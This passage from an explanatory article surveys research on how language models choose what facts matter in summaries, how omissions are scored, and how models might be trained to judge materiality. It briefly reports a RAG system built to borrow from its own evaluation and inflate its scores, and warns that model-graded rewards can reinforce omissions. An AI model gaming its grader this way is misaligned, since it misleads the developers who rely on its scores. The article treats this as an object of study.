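| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

A model could agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert's rating combines a view that all the experts share with a personal part that is independent of everyone else's. If two experts correlate at *r*, a rater who knew the shared view exactly would correlate with each expert at √*r*. The third column gives this estimate, which is rough because it comes from at most five experts and 21 questions. For astrophysics, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and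 the experts' slightly exceeds it.

GPT-4o-mini's summaries of meetings, where the experts agree most, follow the experts' priorities fairly well and far better than random summaries do. The experts also agree moderately on clinical trials, but the model's summaries of those do hardly better than random ones. This is the more worrying result, because the experts had a shared view that the model could have matched.

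There may be no single right ranking for astrophysics. The correlations between pairs of experts vary so much that some must be negative, meaning those pairs tended towards opposite orders. Asked how important it is to cover a study's challenges or limitations, the five astrophysicists answered 1, 1, 5, 2 and 4. One considered this a detail for people who want to read the full paper, and another thought it was the main body of a discussion section. A test that scored a model against only one of these experts would mostly measure whether the model shares that person's taste. The experts would probably disagree less if they knew who would read the summary and what decision it would inform.

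### Asking a model what matters

The researchers also asked each model to rate the questions five times, in a different order each time, with nearly the same instructions as the experts. GPT-4o's ratings correlated across runs at 0.76, but those of OLMo, a small open model, correlated at only 0.20. The correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries averaged 0.33 and was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56.

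In one example, the physicians all rated the statistical results of a trial 5 for importance. The model rated them 4.0, but the score from its summaries, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. The order was reversed for the study's implications and recommendations, which scored 4.6 in the summaries, 3.6 in the model's rating and 2.0 among the physicians. One physician wrote that working out the implications is the reader's job.

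The formula may exaggerate the first of these gaps. When an answer lists many statistical results, a 200-word summary can report the important ones and still support only half of the answer's claims. The summaries scored 4.6 on the question about the trial's main outcome, so they weren't omitting the results altogether.

For all four kinds of text, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than its summaries were. This may be partly because the experts gave only ratings, and nobody checked whether their own summaries would have followed them. Still, a model's answer to "what matters in a file like this?" seems more useful as a draft list of criteria than as a forecast of what it will put in its report. The contents of its reports can be predicted by having it write some and looking at what they include.

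A model can give sensible ratings without knowing anything about its own behaviour, since its training data contains plenty of advice on what a good summary includes. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict how often they would show other kinds of behaviour in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The frontier models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

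Training may help models report more accurately what they treat as important. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on 5,000 choices that followed random weights for five attributes, without showing the models the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each attribute then correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also found that accurate reports can emerge from sustained training on decisions alone. However, these were simple choices with known weights, unlike deciding what to include in a report on a company.

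### Newer models and ordinary readers

In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) report better agreement between models and people. They work for Glasp, a company that lets people highlight passages on web pages, and they used 120 pages, each highlighted by at least 12 people. They asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to rank each page's sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth.

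Readers tend to highlight sentences that are long or near the beginning, so the selections of a program that keeps the first fifth of every page appear to match theirs. To remove this effect, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38% of the popular sentences and 20% of the matched ones. The program that keeps the first fifth kept both groups at almost the same rate.

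They then scored a single reader's highlights against everyone else's in the same way. The reader's highlights had an advantage of 0.182 over the matching sentences, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.4 and 0.230 for Claude Opus 5, with overlapping margins of error. A word-counting method from 1958 reached 0.088 on the full set of pages, so about half of GPT-5.4's score there doesn't require a language model.

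This seems to conflict with the weak agreement in the 2025 study, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe do not resolve it. One possible reason they give is that they asked for an explicit ranking, while the earlier study looked at summaries. That fits the earlier results, since GPT-4o-mini also came closer to the experts' judgments when it gave ratings. The newer models may also be better, but nobody has repeated this comparison between ratings and summaries on them. Highlights also record what people browsing the web wanted to keep, which may have little to do with what a buyer needs.

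The advantage was 0.158 when the prompt asked which sentences were important to keep, but only 0.074 when it asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight. None of these prompts, or those in the 2025 study, specified what decision the reader faced. A next experiment could run the length-limited probe twice on the same files, once asking for a plain summary and once asking for one written for a buyer who expects to coat 10,000 tonnes a year. If the model can judge materiality, the tonnage limit and the lawsuit should appear in much shorter summaries when the prompt describes the buyer.

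### Position and other surface cues

A model may also select a fact because of where it appears in the input. When large models answer questions, position now has only a small effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer in one of 20 documents and varied which one. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. When asked for a summary, though, a model has to choose which facts to include.

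Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, studied what plot summaries include, using 150 novels. They matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes and compared summaries by nine models with Wikipedia's. On a scale from 0 (the beginning of the book) to 1 (the end), the average position was 0.54 for Wikipedia's summaries and 0.57 for those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but coverage in GPT 5.4's summaries spikes noticeably at the very end of the book. GPT 5.4 still covered more chapters than Wikipedia, skipping 17% compared with Wikipedia's 22%.

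The models averaged 0.57 when they received the full text and 0.53 when they received only the title and author and worked from memory. Having the text in the input therefore seems to cause most of the shift. The shift may not be a mistake, because endings matter in novels and Wikipedia's editors are not the final authority on how much.

Earlier work found different patterns. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reported that models summarised the beginning and end of long documents faithfully and neglected the middle. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the rest. Zhou and colleagues also found a moderate preference for early words, strongest for news articles, which is reasonable because journalists put the most important facts first.

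The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model and the text, so it is hard to correct for in advance. The effect matters most when the order is unrelated to importance. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favour whichever group came first. In a sale like Harrow Lane's, the seller decides the order of the folders. An easy check is to give the model the same file in several random orders. If the report mentions the lawsuit only when the board minutes come last, the model isn't selecting the lawsuit for its content.

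Other surface features can attract a model's attention. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, names of people and organisations consistently got the highest scores. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that their model strongly preferred sentences that define something, while readers hardly did. This could be a problem with contracts, which often begin with pages of definitions and name the parties in nearly every clause. The Harrow Lane amendment may contain neither definitions nor names.

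## Scoring answers for missing or wrong key information

A report on Harrow Lane can leave out the permit amendment without containing a false statement. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter distinguishes omissions, where a text lacks important information, from hallucinations, where it contains something untrue. A quick search of the papers from a major 2025 conference on language processing found 96 that mention hallucination and none that mention omission. The search probably undercounts work on omissions, because some researchers study the same problem under the name of recall. Hallucinations get more attention because they are easier to check for. A checker can split the text into claims and look each one up, whereas finding an omission first requires someone to decide what the text should have contained.

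### Vital and okay facts

NIST piloted such lists with systems that answered questions like "Who is Christopher Reeve?" As Voorhees describes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, an assessor read all the systems' responses and listed the facts about the subject, which NIST calls nuggets. Each nugget had to be specific enough for the assessor to decide, yes or no, whether a response contained it. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital, meaning any good definition must contain them. The others later became known as "okay" nuggets. NIST then used definition questions in TREC, its large annual evaluation, as Voorhees reported in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (2003).

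Three of the six nuggets on the list for Reeve were vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. One system's response covered the acting, the accident and his work as an activist, which was an okay nugget. Recall counts only vital nuggets, so the activism made no difference and the response had a recall of 2/3.

Recall alone would give full marks to a system that returned the entire document collection. The obvious remedy is to divide the useful facts by all the facts in the response, but the assessors found counting every fact unworkable. NIST used length instead. A response may use 100 characters for each nugget it contains, vital or okay, and a longer one has a precision of

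*P = allowed length ÷ actual length.*

Responses within the allowance have a precision of 1. The final score combines precision *P* and recall *R*, treating recall as five times as important:

*F = 26PR ÷ (25P + R).*

The response about Reeve is roughly 170 characters, within its allowance of 300, so it scores 0.68. At 3,000 characters, it would still have scored 0.55. The formula therefore penalizes padding very little, which would matter for a buyer with limited time.

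When a second assessor made a separate list and scored the same eight sets of responses, only two nearly tied systems changed places. But *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that in the later 2004 TREC test, the median score across all systems was zero for 41 of the 64 questions. Many questions had only one or two vital nuggets, and a response that missed them scored zero. In the 2005 test, the only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter aircraft was that the first ones date from 1974. All-or-nothing scoring suits facts that settle a decision, and this date is hardly such a fact.

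### Weights from several people

One way to get finer weights is to ask more people. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, collected several human summaries of the same news articles and weighted each piece of content by the number of summaries that included it. All four summaries of articles about the Lockerbie bombing mentioned that two Libyans stood accused, so this has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, which has a weight of 3. They call the method the pyramid, because few pieces of content appear in every summary and many appear in only one. A new summary's score is

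*total weight of its content ÷ highest total possible with the same number of pieces.*

Suppose a pyramid has two pieces of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best four-piece summary has total weight 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. Six different selections reach this total, so writers can make different choices without losing marks. A summary with one piece of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores 11/14, or 0.79.

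The method needs at least five human summaries to give stable results. One person's summary of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries but 0.52 against nine, because it left out facts that most of the additional writers included.

Popularity can also be a poor measure of materiality. If five lawyers summarised the Harrow Lane file and only one noticed the lawsuit in the board minutes, the lawsuit would have the lowest possible weight. Lin and Demner-Fushman's version avoids this problem by having everybody vote on the same list. They recruited nine people to label TREC's existing nuggets as vital or okay, added NIST's labels, and weighted each nugget by its number of "vital" votes.

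For the 2005 test, system rankings based on NIST's labels had an average correlation of 0.88 with rankings based on each of the other nine people's labels. Rankings based on the combined weights had an average correlation of 0.93 with each person's. Part of this gain is automatic, because the combined weights include that person's own votes. Adding a second assessor made a statistically significant difference, but adding more did not. This suggests that two people are enough to compare systems, though perhaps not to decide how much a particular fact matters.

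### Letting a model write the list

NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per topic to write a list of nuggets by hand. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, used GPT-4o instead. The model updates a list of up to 30 nuggets as it reads the relevant documents. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and a program keeps the top 20. The model also judges whether each answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full.

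The researchers compared these scores with the assessors' on 56 topics, using 45 sets of answers from RAG systems. Averaged over topics, the automatic scores ranked the systems much as the assessors did. The correlation was 0.89 where assessors had edited a list drafted by GPT-4o, and 0.73 where they had written their own. If there are no ties, a correlation of this type of 0.89 means that the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order.

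On individual topics, the correlation for the edited lists averaged only 0.49, which corresponds to agreement on about three quarters of pairs, compared with half by guessing. The correlation rose to 0.66 when people edited the list and the model only checked the answers against it. Fully automatic scoring can therefore show which of two systems is better overall, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a single report missed something important.

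The main objection to automatic scoring is that the model that decides which facts are vital may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. What models include in their summaries often matches only weakly what experts consider important. Suppose both models treat the sentence about the lawsuit as minor. One leaves it out of the report, the other labels it "okay", and the report gets full marks. If a developer uses these scores as a training reward, training will reinforce the omission.

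GPT-4o labeled facts differently from people. On the topics where assessors wrote their own lists, they marked 59% of the nuggets as vital, compared with 70% on GPT-4o's lists for the same topics. The label is less useful for telling nuggets apart when more of them are marked vital.

There is also direct evidence that systems receive inflated scores when they run on the same model that generated the nuggets. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) presents a RAG system that deliberately borrows ideas from the evaluation, to test how much this raises its scores. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) includes systems of this kind in a comparison of automatic and human-written nuggets. When Llama generated the nuggets, the systems that also ran on Llama received highly inflated scores. Nuggets generated by Claude and tied to source documents gave scores closer to those from human-written nuggets. But switching to another model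 family helps only if that family overlooks different information, and models from different families tend to keep similar content in their summaries.

Human editing is a partial remedy. NIST's assessors spent about an hour on each topic, so they did more than approve the draft. But a draft can influence its editor, which may be partly why the edited lists agreed better with the automatic scores than the handwritten lists did. Part of the difference comes from the number of topics, since the correlation for the edited lists falls from 0.89 to 0.83 when only 20 topics are used, the same number as for the handwritten lists. It would be safer to have people write the list before they see the model's version, for at least a sample of files.

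### What equal weighting hides

The usual way to score factual accuracy is to split an answer into claims and calculate its precision, the share of claims that reliable sources support. Suppose a report on Harrow Lane makes 20 claims, and only the ones about the current tonnage limit and the lawsuit are vital. If the report gives the old limit of 12,000 tonnes and everything else is right, its precision is 95% overall but only 50% on the vital claims.

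Now suppose the report leaves the limit out. All 19 remaining claims are correct, so its precision is 100%. Vital precision is also 100%, because the only vital claim left, the lawsuit, is correct. The omission lowers only recall, which is measured against a list independent of the report.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, combine both approaches in a set of measures called VITAL:

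*vital precision = vital claims that sources support ÷ vital claims in the answer*

*vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer contains ÷ vital nuggets for the question.*

Two further measures score the whole answer. The first is 1 if any vital claim lacks support, and the second is 1 if any vital nugget is missing. Each is otherwise 0.

To test these measures, the researchers built VitalErrors, which has 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph. It then wrote one version without the most important piece of information and another with that piece wrong, changing as little else as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the normal answer gives the Apache, the second version omits that sentence, and the third replaces "Apache" with "Sioux". The third version still mentions the Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence,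 so some of these errors also make the answer contradict itself.

The table shows the results, in percent, for questions with a single right answer. For the last two rows, lower is better.

| Measure | Normal | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
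| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

A wrong key fact lowers ordinary precision by 6 points and vital precision by 24. A missing key fact has almost no effect on either precision score, but it lowers ordinary recall by 9 points and vital recall by 25, nearly half of vital recall's original value.

The advantage is much smaller for open-ended requests, such as for somebody's biography, where a wrong key fact lowers ordinary precision by 5 points and vital precision by 7. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital for these requests, compared with about 4 for the other questions, so a single error has less effect on vital precision. "Summarise this company's file" is also an open-ended request. Asking instead what could change a decision to pay $40 million should produce fewer vital facts and a more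 sensitive score.

A reviewer could not use the flag in the last row of the table to find answers with the key fact removed. In an equal mixture of normal and altered answers, only 56% of the flagged answers would be altered ones, compared with 50% for random flagging. Some of the normal answers probably lacked vital facts too, because GPT-4o wrote them without seeing the documents that the nuggets came from.

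GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose what to remove, labelled the claims and did the grading. The experiment therefore shows that the VITAL measures respond to facts that GPT-4o considers important. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may carry the model's biases. Repeating the test on a few hundred questions, with people labelling the claims and choosing the errors, would show how much any such biases affect the results.

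### Finer ratings and structured rubrics

Other researchers have replaced the vital and okay labels with a scale. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract reference facts from documents found by a search and have a model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience within the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

*importance = α × relevance + β × salience*

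*weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all reference facts.*

The settings α and β determine how much each rating counts, and in the main version both equal 1. Suppose the Harrow Lane lawsuit gets 5 for relevance and 2 for salience, since it is peripheral to what the company does. Its importance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The fact that Harrow Lane coats steel parts might get 2 for relevance and 5 for salience, because the buyer already knows it but it is central to the company. Its importance is also 1.25, so leaving out the lawsuit would lower a report's score no more than leaving out what the company does. For materiality, it would make sense to give salience little or no weight.

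The actual ratings may be better than this, because the instructions to the model define salience differently from the paper's main text. Under those instructions, the model rates how important a fact is for answering the question and gives a 5 to facts whose absence "would seriously harm the answer". This definition is close to materiality, but it also makes the two ratings hard to tell apart. Jafari and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

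They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and found that models cover the most important facts better than the full set. They also conclude that models generally do better on precision than on recall, although three of the six did the opposite on one of the three sets of questions. In the biographies, sources supported at most 14% of any model's claims, which is so low that the search probably missed much of the relevant evidence.

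Lists also treat every fact as separate, a weakness that *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each rubric combines up to five kinds of item: a single fact, a list that the answer must cover completely, a list from which a few examples are enough, a sequence of steps, and a relationship between things. Each item is also labelled as critical, valuable or context.

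Fixed rules then turn the rubric into simple checks, about 15 per question. If an answer should name any two of seven dishes, there is one critical check for naming at least two and a valuable check for each of the seven. A sequence gets a check for each step and another for their order. In a rubric for Harrow Lane, the order check could catch a report that mentions both tonnage limits but says the permit replaced the amendment. A relationship item could require the report to connect the insurance policy with the lawsuit.

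Within each level of importance, the score is

*(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).*

The overall score weights critical checks at 60%, valuable ones at 30% and context at 10%. Suppose an answer meets three of four critical checks. If it leaves out the fourth fact, its critical score is 3/4, or 0.75, but if it contradicts that fact, the score drops to (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. The heavier penalty for contradicting a fact is reasonable when readers can notice a gap and look elsewhere. But a buyer whose report mentions no lawsuits will probably assume there are none, so omitting a material fact may deserve the same penalty as misstating it.

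Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 53.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6%. Omissions were far more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 39% and contradicted 3%. Some of the difficulty comes from recognising the object in the photograph. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object.

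Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics and graded the answers, and Gemini models took first, second and fourth place. Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.8, which put all 14 models in the same order and gave each a score within 1.8 points of Gemini's. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when grading. However, both graders used the same rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rubrics favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention.

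People revised the rubrics in two rounds, checking the cited sources and looking for missing items and facts given the wrong level of importance. That reduces the risk, but they still started from the model's draft. Scoring the same answers against some rubrics that people wrote from scratch would show how much of Gemini's lead depends on the drafts.

### Harmful omissions in medicine

Reiter gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor they feel hot all the time. If a summary of the consultation omits this, the next doctor to read it could misdiagnose the patient, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Doctors can check summaries for such omissions by hand, but they need to know which details matter for that patient.

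The best-known figures on harmful omissions concern recommendations rather than summaries. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) bases its benchmark on real electronic consultations, in which a doctor asks a specialist for advice. The benchmark counts harm from both what a recommendation contains and what it leaves out, and includes doing nothing as a comparison, so that a system can't look safe by recommending very little.

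*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that in an early version with 31 models, up to 22.2% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for 76.6% of that harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) covers a later version with 1,100 tasks, 20 models and four clinical tools that search for documents. Up to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The 22.2% and 24.6% rates describe the worst performers, and they measure potential harm, not injuries to patients. Because omissions accounted for such a large share in both versions, a test of accuracy alone would miss most of the dangerous mistakes.

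The later version of the benchmark uses 12,747 annotations by experts in ten specialties. Doctors therefore judge what matters by considering the consequences for a patient, which avoids the circularity of model-written labels but is expensive. For a buyer's file, lawyers could similarly rate each fact by what the buyer would lose by not knowing it.

How much a model omits can vary a lot between topics. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while Claude Opus scored 0 and three other models scored 0.2. In a control scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 0 and Claude Opus scored 1. A model may sometimes omit information because of its safety training rather than because it misjudges importance, and a rubric that only records what is missing can't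 distinguish these causes.

A simpler approach is to give a model the sources and the answer and ask what is missing. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two other methods, one that breaks texts into small statements and another that compares answers to generated questions. The direct request worked surprisingly well, but it was less robust and gave less detailed results. The researchers had only approximate labels to test against, because existing datasets don't record exactly how complete each answer is. For the Harrow Lane report, a direct request could be a useful second check for missing facts, but the reviewer would still have to decide which ones matter to the buyer.

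## Training models to judge importance

Developers can use a rubric that scores reports for missing facts to train the model that wrote them, by rewarding answers that score well. Other methods use labels on individual passages, or pairs of better and worse answers. In each case, the model learns whatever the scores, labels or preferences measure, which is often something other than materiality.

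### What the labels record

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on hundreds of files like Harrow Lane's. There are at least five places to get labels.

| Source | What it records | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | What experts call important when asked | High, because experts must read every file | Varies with the expert, especially if nobody specifies the decision |
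| Human summaries | What writers kept in limited space | Low if the summaries already exist | Favours what a document is mostly about |
| Expert edits | What a reviewer changed in a draft | Low if reviewers already correct drafts | Misses what the reviewer overlooked, and mixes substance with style |
| Later outcomes | What happened next, such as a change in share price | Low per label, but matching takes care | Includes luck and unrelated news |
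| Removal tests | Whether a model's output changes without a passage | One extra model run per passage | Misses repeated facts and facts the model ignores |

Expert ratings are the closest measure of materiality if the experts know what the reader has to decide. An ordinary summary of Harrow Lane's board minutes would teach a model to report the new office and omit the lawsuit. A lawyer's report for an earlier buyer would be a much better example. Edits are useful too, since a lawyer who adds the lawsuit to a draft suggests that the lawsuit is material. A sentence the lawyer left unchanged is harder to interpret, because the lawyer may have approved it or only skimmed it.

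Share prices are attractive as labels because they exist for every listed company and record what investors did rather than what they said, but the raw price change needs adjusting. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) subtracts the market's return on the same day, so a share that falls 4% while the market falls 3% has an abnormal return of −1%. It also assigns a filing published after the market closes to the next trading day, since the earlier price can't reflect it. *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) uses the previous year's data to estimate how strongly each share usually follows the market, and states that this doesn't prove the news caused the remaining change. A news article may also discuss several companies, and attaching it to the wrong share would corrupt the label, a problem *FinSMART* (2026) addresses by filtering.

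Even a price change that is well matched to a filing measures how much the filing surprised investors. If they already expect a lawsuit, the filing that confirms it may not move the price. This partly suits the legal standard, which is based on what a fact adds to the information investors already have. But a single price change for a whole filing doesn't show which of its facts mattered, and privately owned companies have no public share price.

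Training models on share returns can improve their forecasts. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) lets models look up prices and news available on a given date and rewards them according to how the share then performed. Training raised an 8-billion-weight (8B) model's benchmark score from 24.0 to 47.0 and a 30B model's from 27.4 to 54.7, above every frontier model tested. Across all 412 candidates from the latest period, the 30B model still led with 35.2. The 8B model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple momentum rule, which assumes that recent price trends will continue. The models also had access to price histories, so better forecasts don't show that they learned to recognise important facts in documents.

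### Removing a passage to see what changes

A removal test is closer to the definition of materiality as a change of decision. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the influence of a passage as

*influence = quality of the answer with all passages − quality with all passages except this one.*

They measure quality by how much probability the model gives to the known correct answer. Removing a passage from the full set is a different test from adding it to an empty one, and the difference matters for the two Harrow Lane documents, whose bad news changes the buyer's decision only in combination. Adding either document to an empty file changes nothing, but removing either from the full file changes the decision, so a removal test correctly labels both as material.

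The test fails when a third document adds equally bad, independent news. The probability that the purchase succeeds falls to 0.54, and removing any one document raises it only to 0.596, still below the 0.60 the buyer needs. The buyer declines in every case, so the test labels all three documents immaterial. Measuring the change in probability instead of the final decision avoids this. Repeated facts cause a similar problem, and Deng and colleagues remove near-duplicate passages before they calculate influence.

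A more serious weakness of a removal test that uses a model is that it shows what influenced that model, which may have ignored something a careful buyer would consider. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) found this problem in finance. They took 20 complete annual reports, each containing a specific disclosure such as a legal settlement or how close the company was to breaching its loan terms. They replaced the disclosure with neutral text, deleted other passages that repeated its figures, and measured how much the probability of a "sell" recommendation changed.

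In extracts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure moved the recommendation of Liu and Liu's most capable open model by 3.7 percentage points on average, with a margin of error that just included zero. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and the margin excluded zero. In the complete reports, the effect was 0.0 points, even though the model found the disclosure in all 20 reports when asked about it directly.

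A single disclosure may reasonably matter less in a full report because the report contains other facts about the company. To rule out this explanation, Liu and Liu wrote disclosures for 12 other companies and lengthened the input only with unrelated text. The effect on the base version of Qwen3.5 9B fell from 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens to 0.4 at 128,000, about the same as the effect of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. The larger Qwen3.5 27B retained more of the effect, which fell from 10.5 points to 3.4. For the commercial model qwen3.8-max, the disclosure added 6.1 points to the estimated probability of default in a short filing and 3.2 in the longest, but this decline could be due to chance.

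Removal tests on complete files would label some facts immaterial because the model had neglected them, and training on those labels would reinforce the neglect. It would be safer to run the test on a short extract that includes the decision, then use the resulting label to train the model on the full file.

One remedy needs no training. When the system restated the disclosure's key facts in a structured form just before asking for the decision, the disclosure's effect at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points. Extra reasoning didn't restore the effect, and summarising the filing in chunks removed it even at 2,000 tokens because the notes left the disclosure out. But restatement works only if a person or model has already identified which fact to restate.

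### Teaching a small model to select passages

The oldest way to train a model to judge importance is supervised content selection. A program compares a document with a human summary, labels the sentences that resemble the summary as important, and learns to predict those labels from features such as sentence position, sentence length and word frequency. Position helps with news articles but not with a seller's folders.

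Newer systems use a large model to label the training data and train a small one to reproduce the labels, which is called distillation. In *Provence* (2025), Llama 3 8B answers search questions from a retrieved passage and cites the sentences it used. A much smaller model learns to predict those sentences, so that a RAG system can delete the others before its main model reads the passage. The training questions come from a set of 370,000, far more than experts could label. In a buyer's file, the small model could delete a fact nobody asked about before the main model processes the text.

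Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024), in *DIRAS*, made the standard for relevance explicit. Each example has a question about a company's climate report, a definition of what counts as relevant to that question, and a paragraph. GPT-4 judged whether the paragraph helps answer the question and gave its confidence. The dataset had only 1,200 examples, from 20 questions with 60 paragraphs each. Half the paragraphs came from the top search results and half from further down, so that the small models also saw plenty of irrelevant text.

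The test used 11 new questions and 30 new reports. The trained Llama 3 8B ranked paragraphs about as well as GPT-4, scoring 89.2 out of 100 compared with 88.5. On yes-or-no labels it was slightly worse, at 82.1 compared with 86.3. The human annotators followed definitions that GPT-4 had drafted, and both models saw the same definitions. The test therefore measures how well a model applies a given definition, not whether an expert would have chosen it.

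The second test used analysts' markings on full sustainability reports, in which they had rated 595 paragraphs from partly to highly relevant. On a measure of how well the top five results match those ratings, the trained model scored 67.6, GPT-4 scored 60.9, and a random order scored 50.9. The model also labeled some paragraphs relevant that the analysts had not marked. When people rechecked a sample of these, nearly all of those the model had labeled with over 99% confidence were relevant. An expert who leaves a passage unmarked may therefore never have considered it.

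The skill carried over to new questions, new reports and a different group of readers, but all the documents were about climate and sustainability. A developer could adapt the method to materiality by changing the definition from "helps to answer the question" to "could change a decision to pay $40 million for this company". Nobody has tested how well a small model would learn that definition. DIRAS also judges each paragraph separately, so it would probably miss the value of the insurance policy that covers the lawsuit.

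Deng and colleagues' selector avoids this limitation by reading all the retrieved passages together. They trained it to predict the influence scores from their removal tests, since running those tests for every question would be slow and require the correct answer. About 80% of the scores were close to zero, so a selector could have done well in training by rating every passage unimportant. To prevent this, they dropped many easy examples and created harder ones by mixing useful passages with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the added examples, performance on four tasks fell by 12% on average.

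The selector's scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.75 with the true influence scores. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one passage, selecting passages this way raised Llama 3 8B's score from 41.0 to 47.5. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the score from 27.1 to 31.0. The model scored 30.1 there with no passages, so most of the gain came from undoing the harm done by bad search results. The selector also needs separate training for each task, which suggests that it learned which passages improve scores on that task, not how to judge importance in general.

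### Preference training on paired answers

Preference training takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For Harrow Lane, the pair could be two reports that are identical except that one includes the lawsuit.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, applied this to citations, with a removal test choosing the better answer. A model answers a question about a long document and cites the sentences that support each statement. The reward for a citation is

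*reward = log P(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement, given everything except them).*

Suppose the model assigns the statement a probability of 0.5 given only the cited sentences and 0.05 given everything else. The reward is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 2.3. If another page repeats the fact, that 0.05 might become 0.4, and the reward would drop to 0.22 even though the citation is just as good.

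Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citations for each statement and put the one with the highest reward in the preferred answer. Training an 8B model on 2,000 pairs of answers built this way raised its average citation score on five tests from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100. The tests covered several kinds of question and summarising government reports, so the gain wasn't limited to one task. Answer quality barely rose, from 69.6 to 69.8, which is unsurprising because both answers in a pair made the same statements and differed only in their citations. Teaching a model to include more important facts would require pairs that differ in which facts they include.

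### Reinforcement learning with weighted rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for the scoring. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and had GPT-4o and o3-mini turn the reference answers into a separate rubric for each question. In its weighted form, the reward is

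*reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.*

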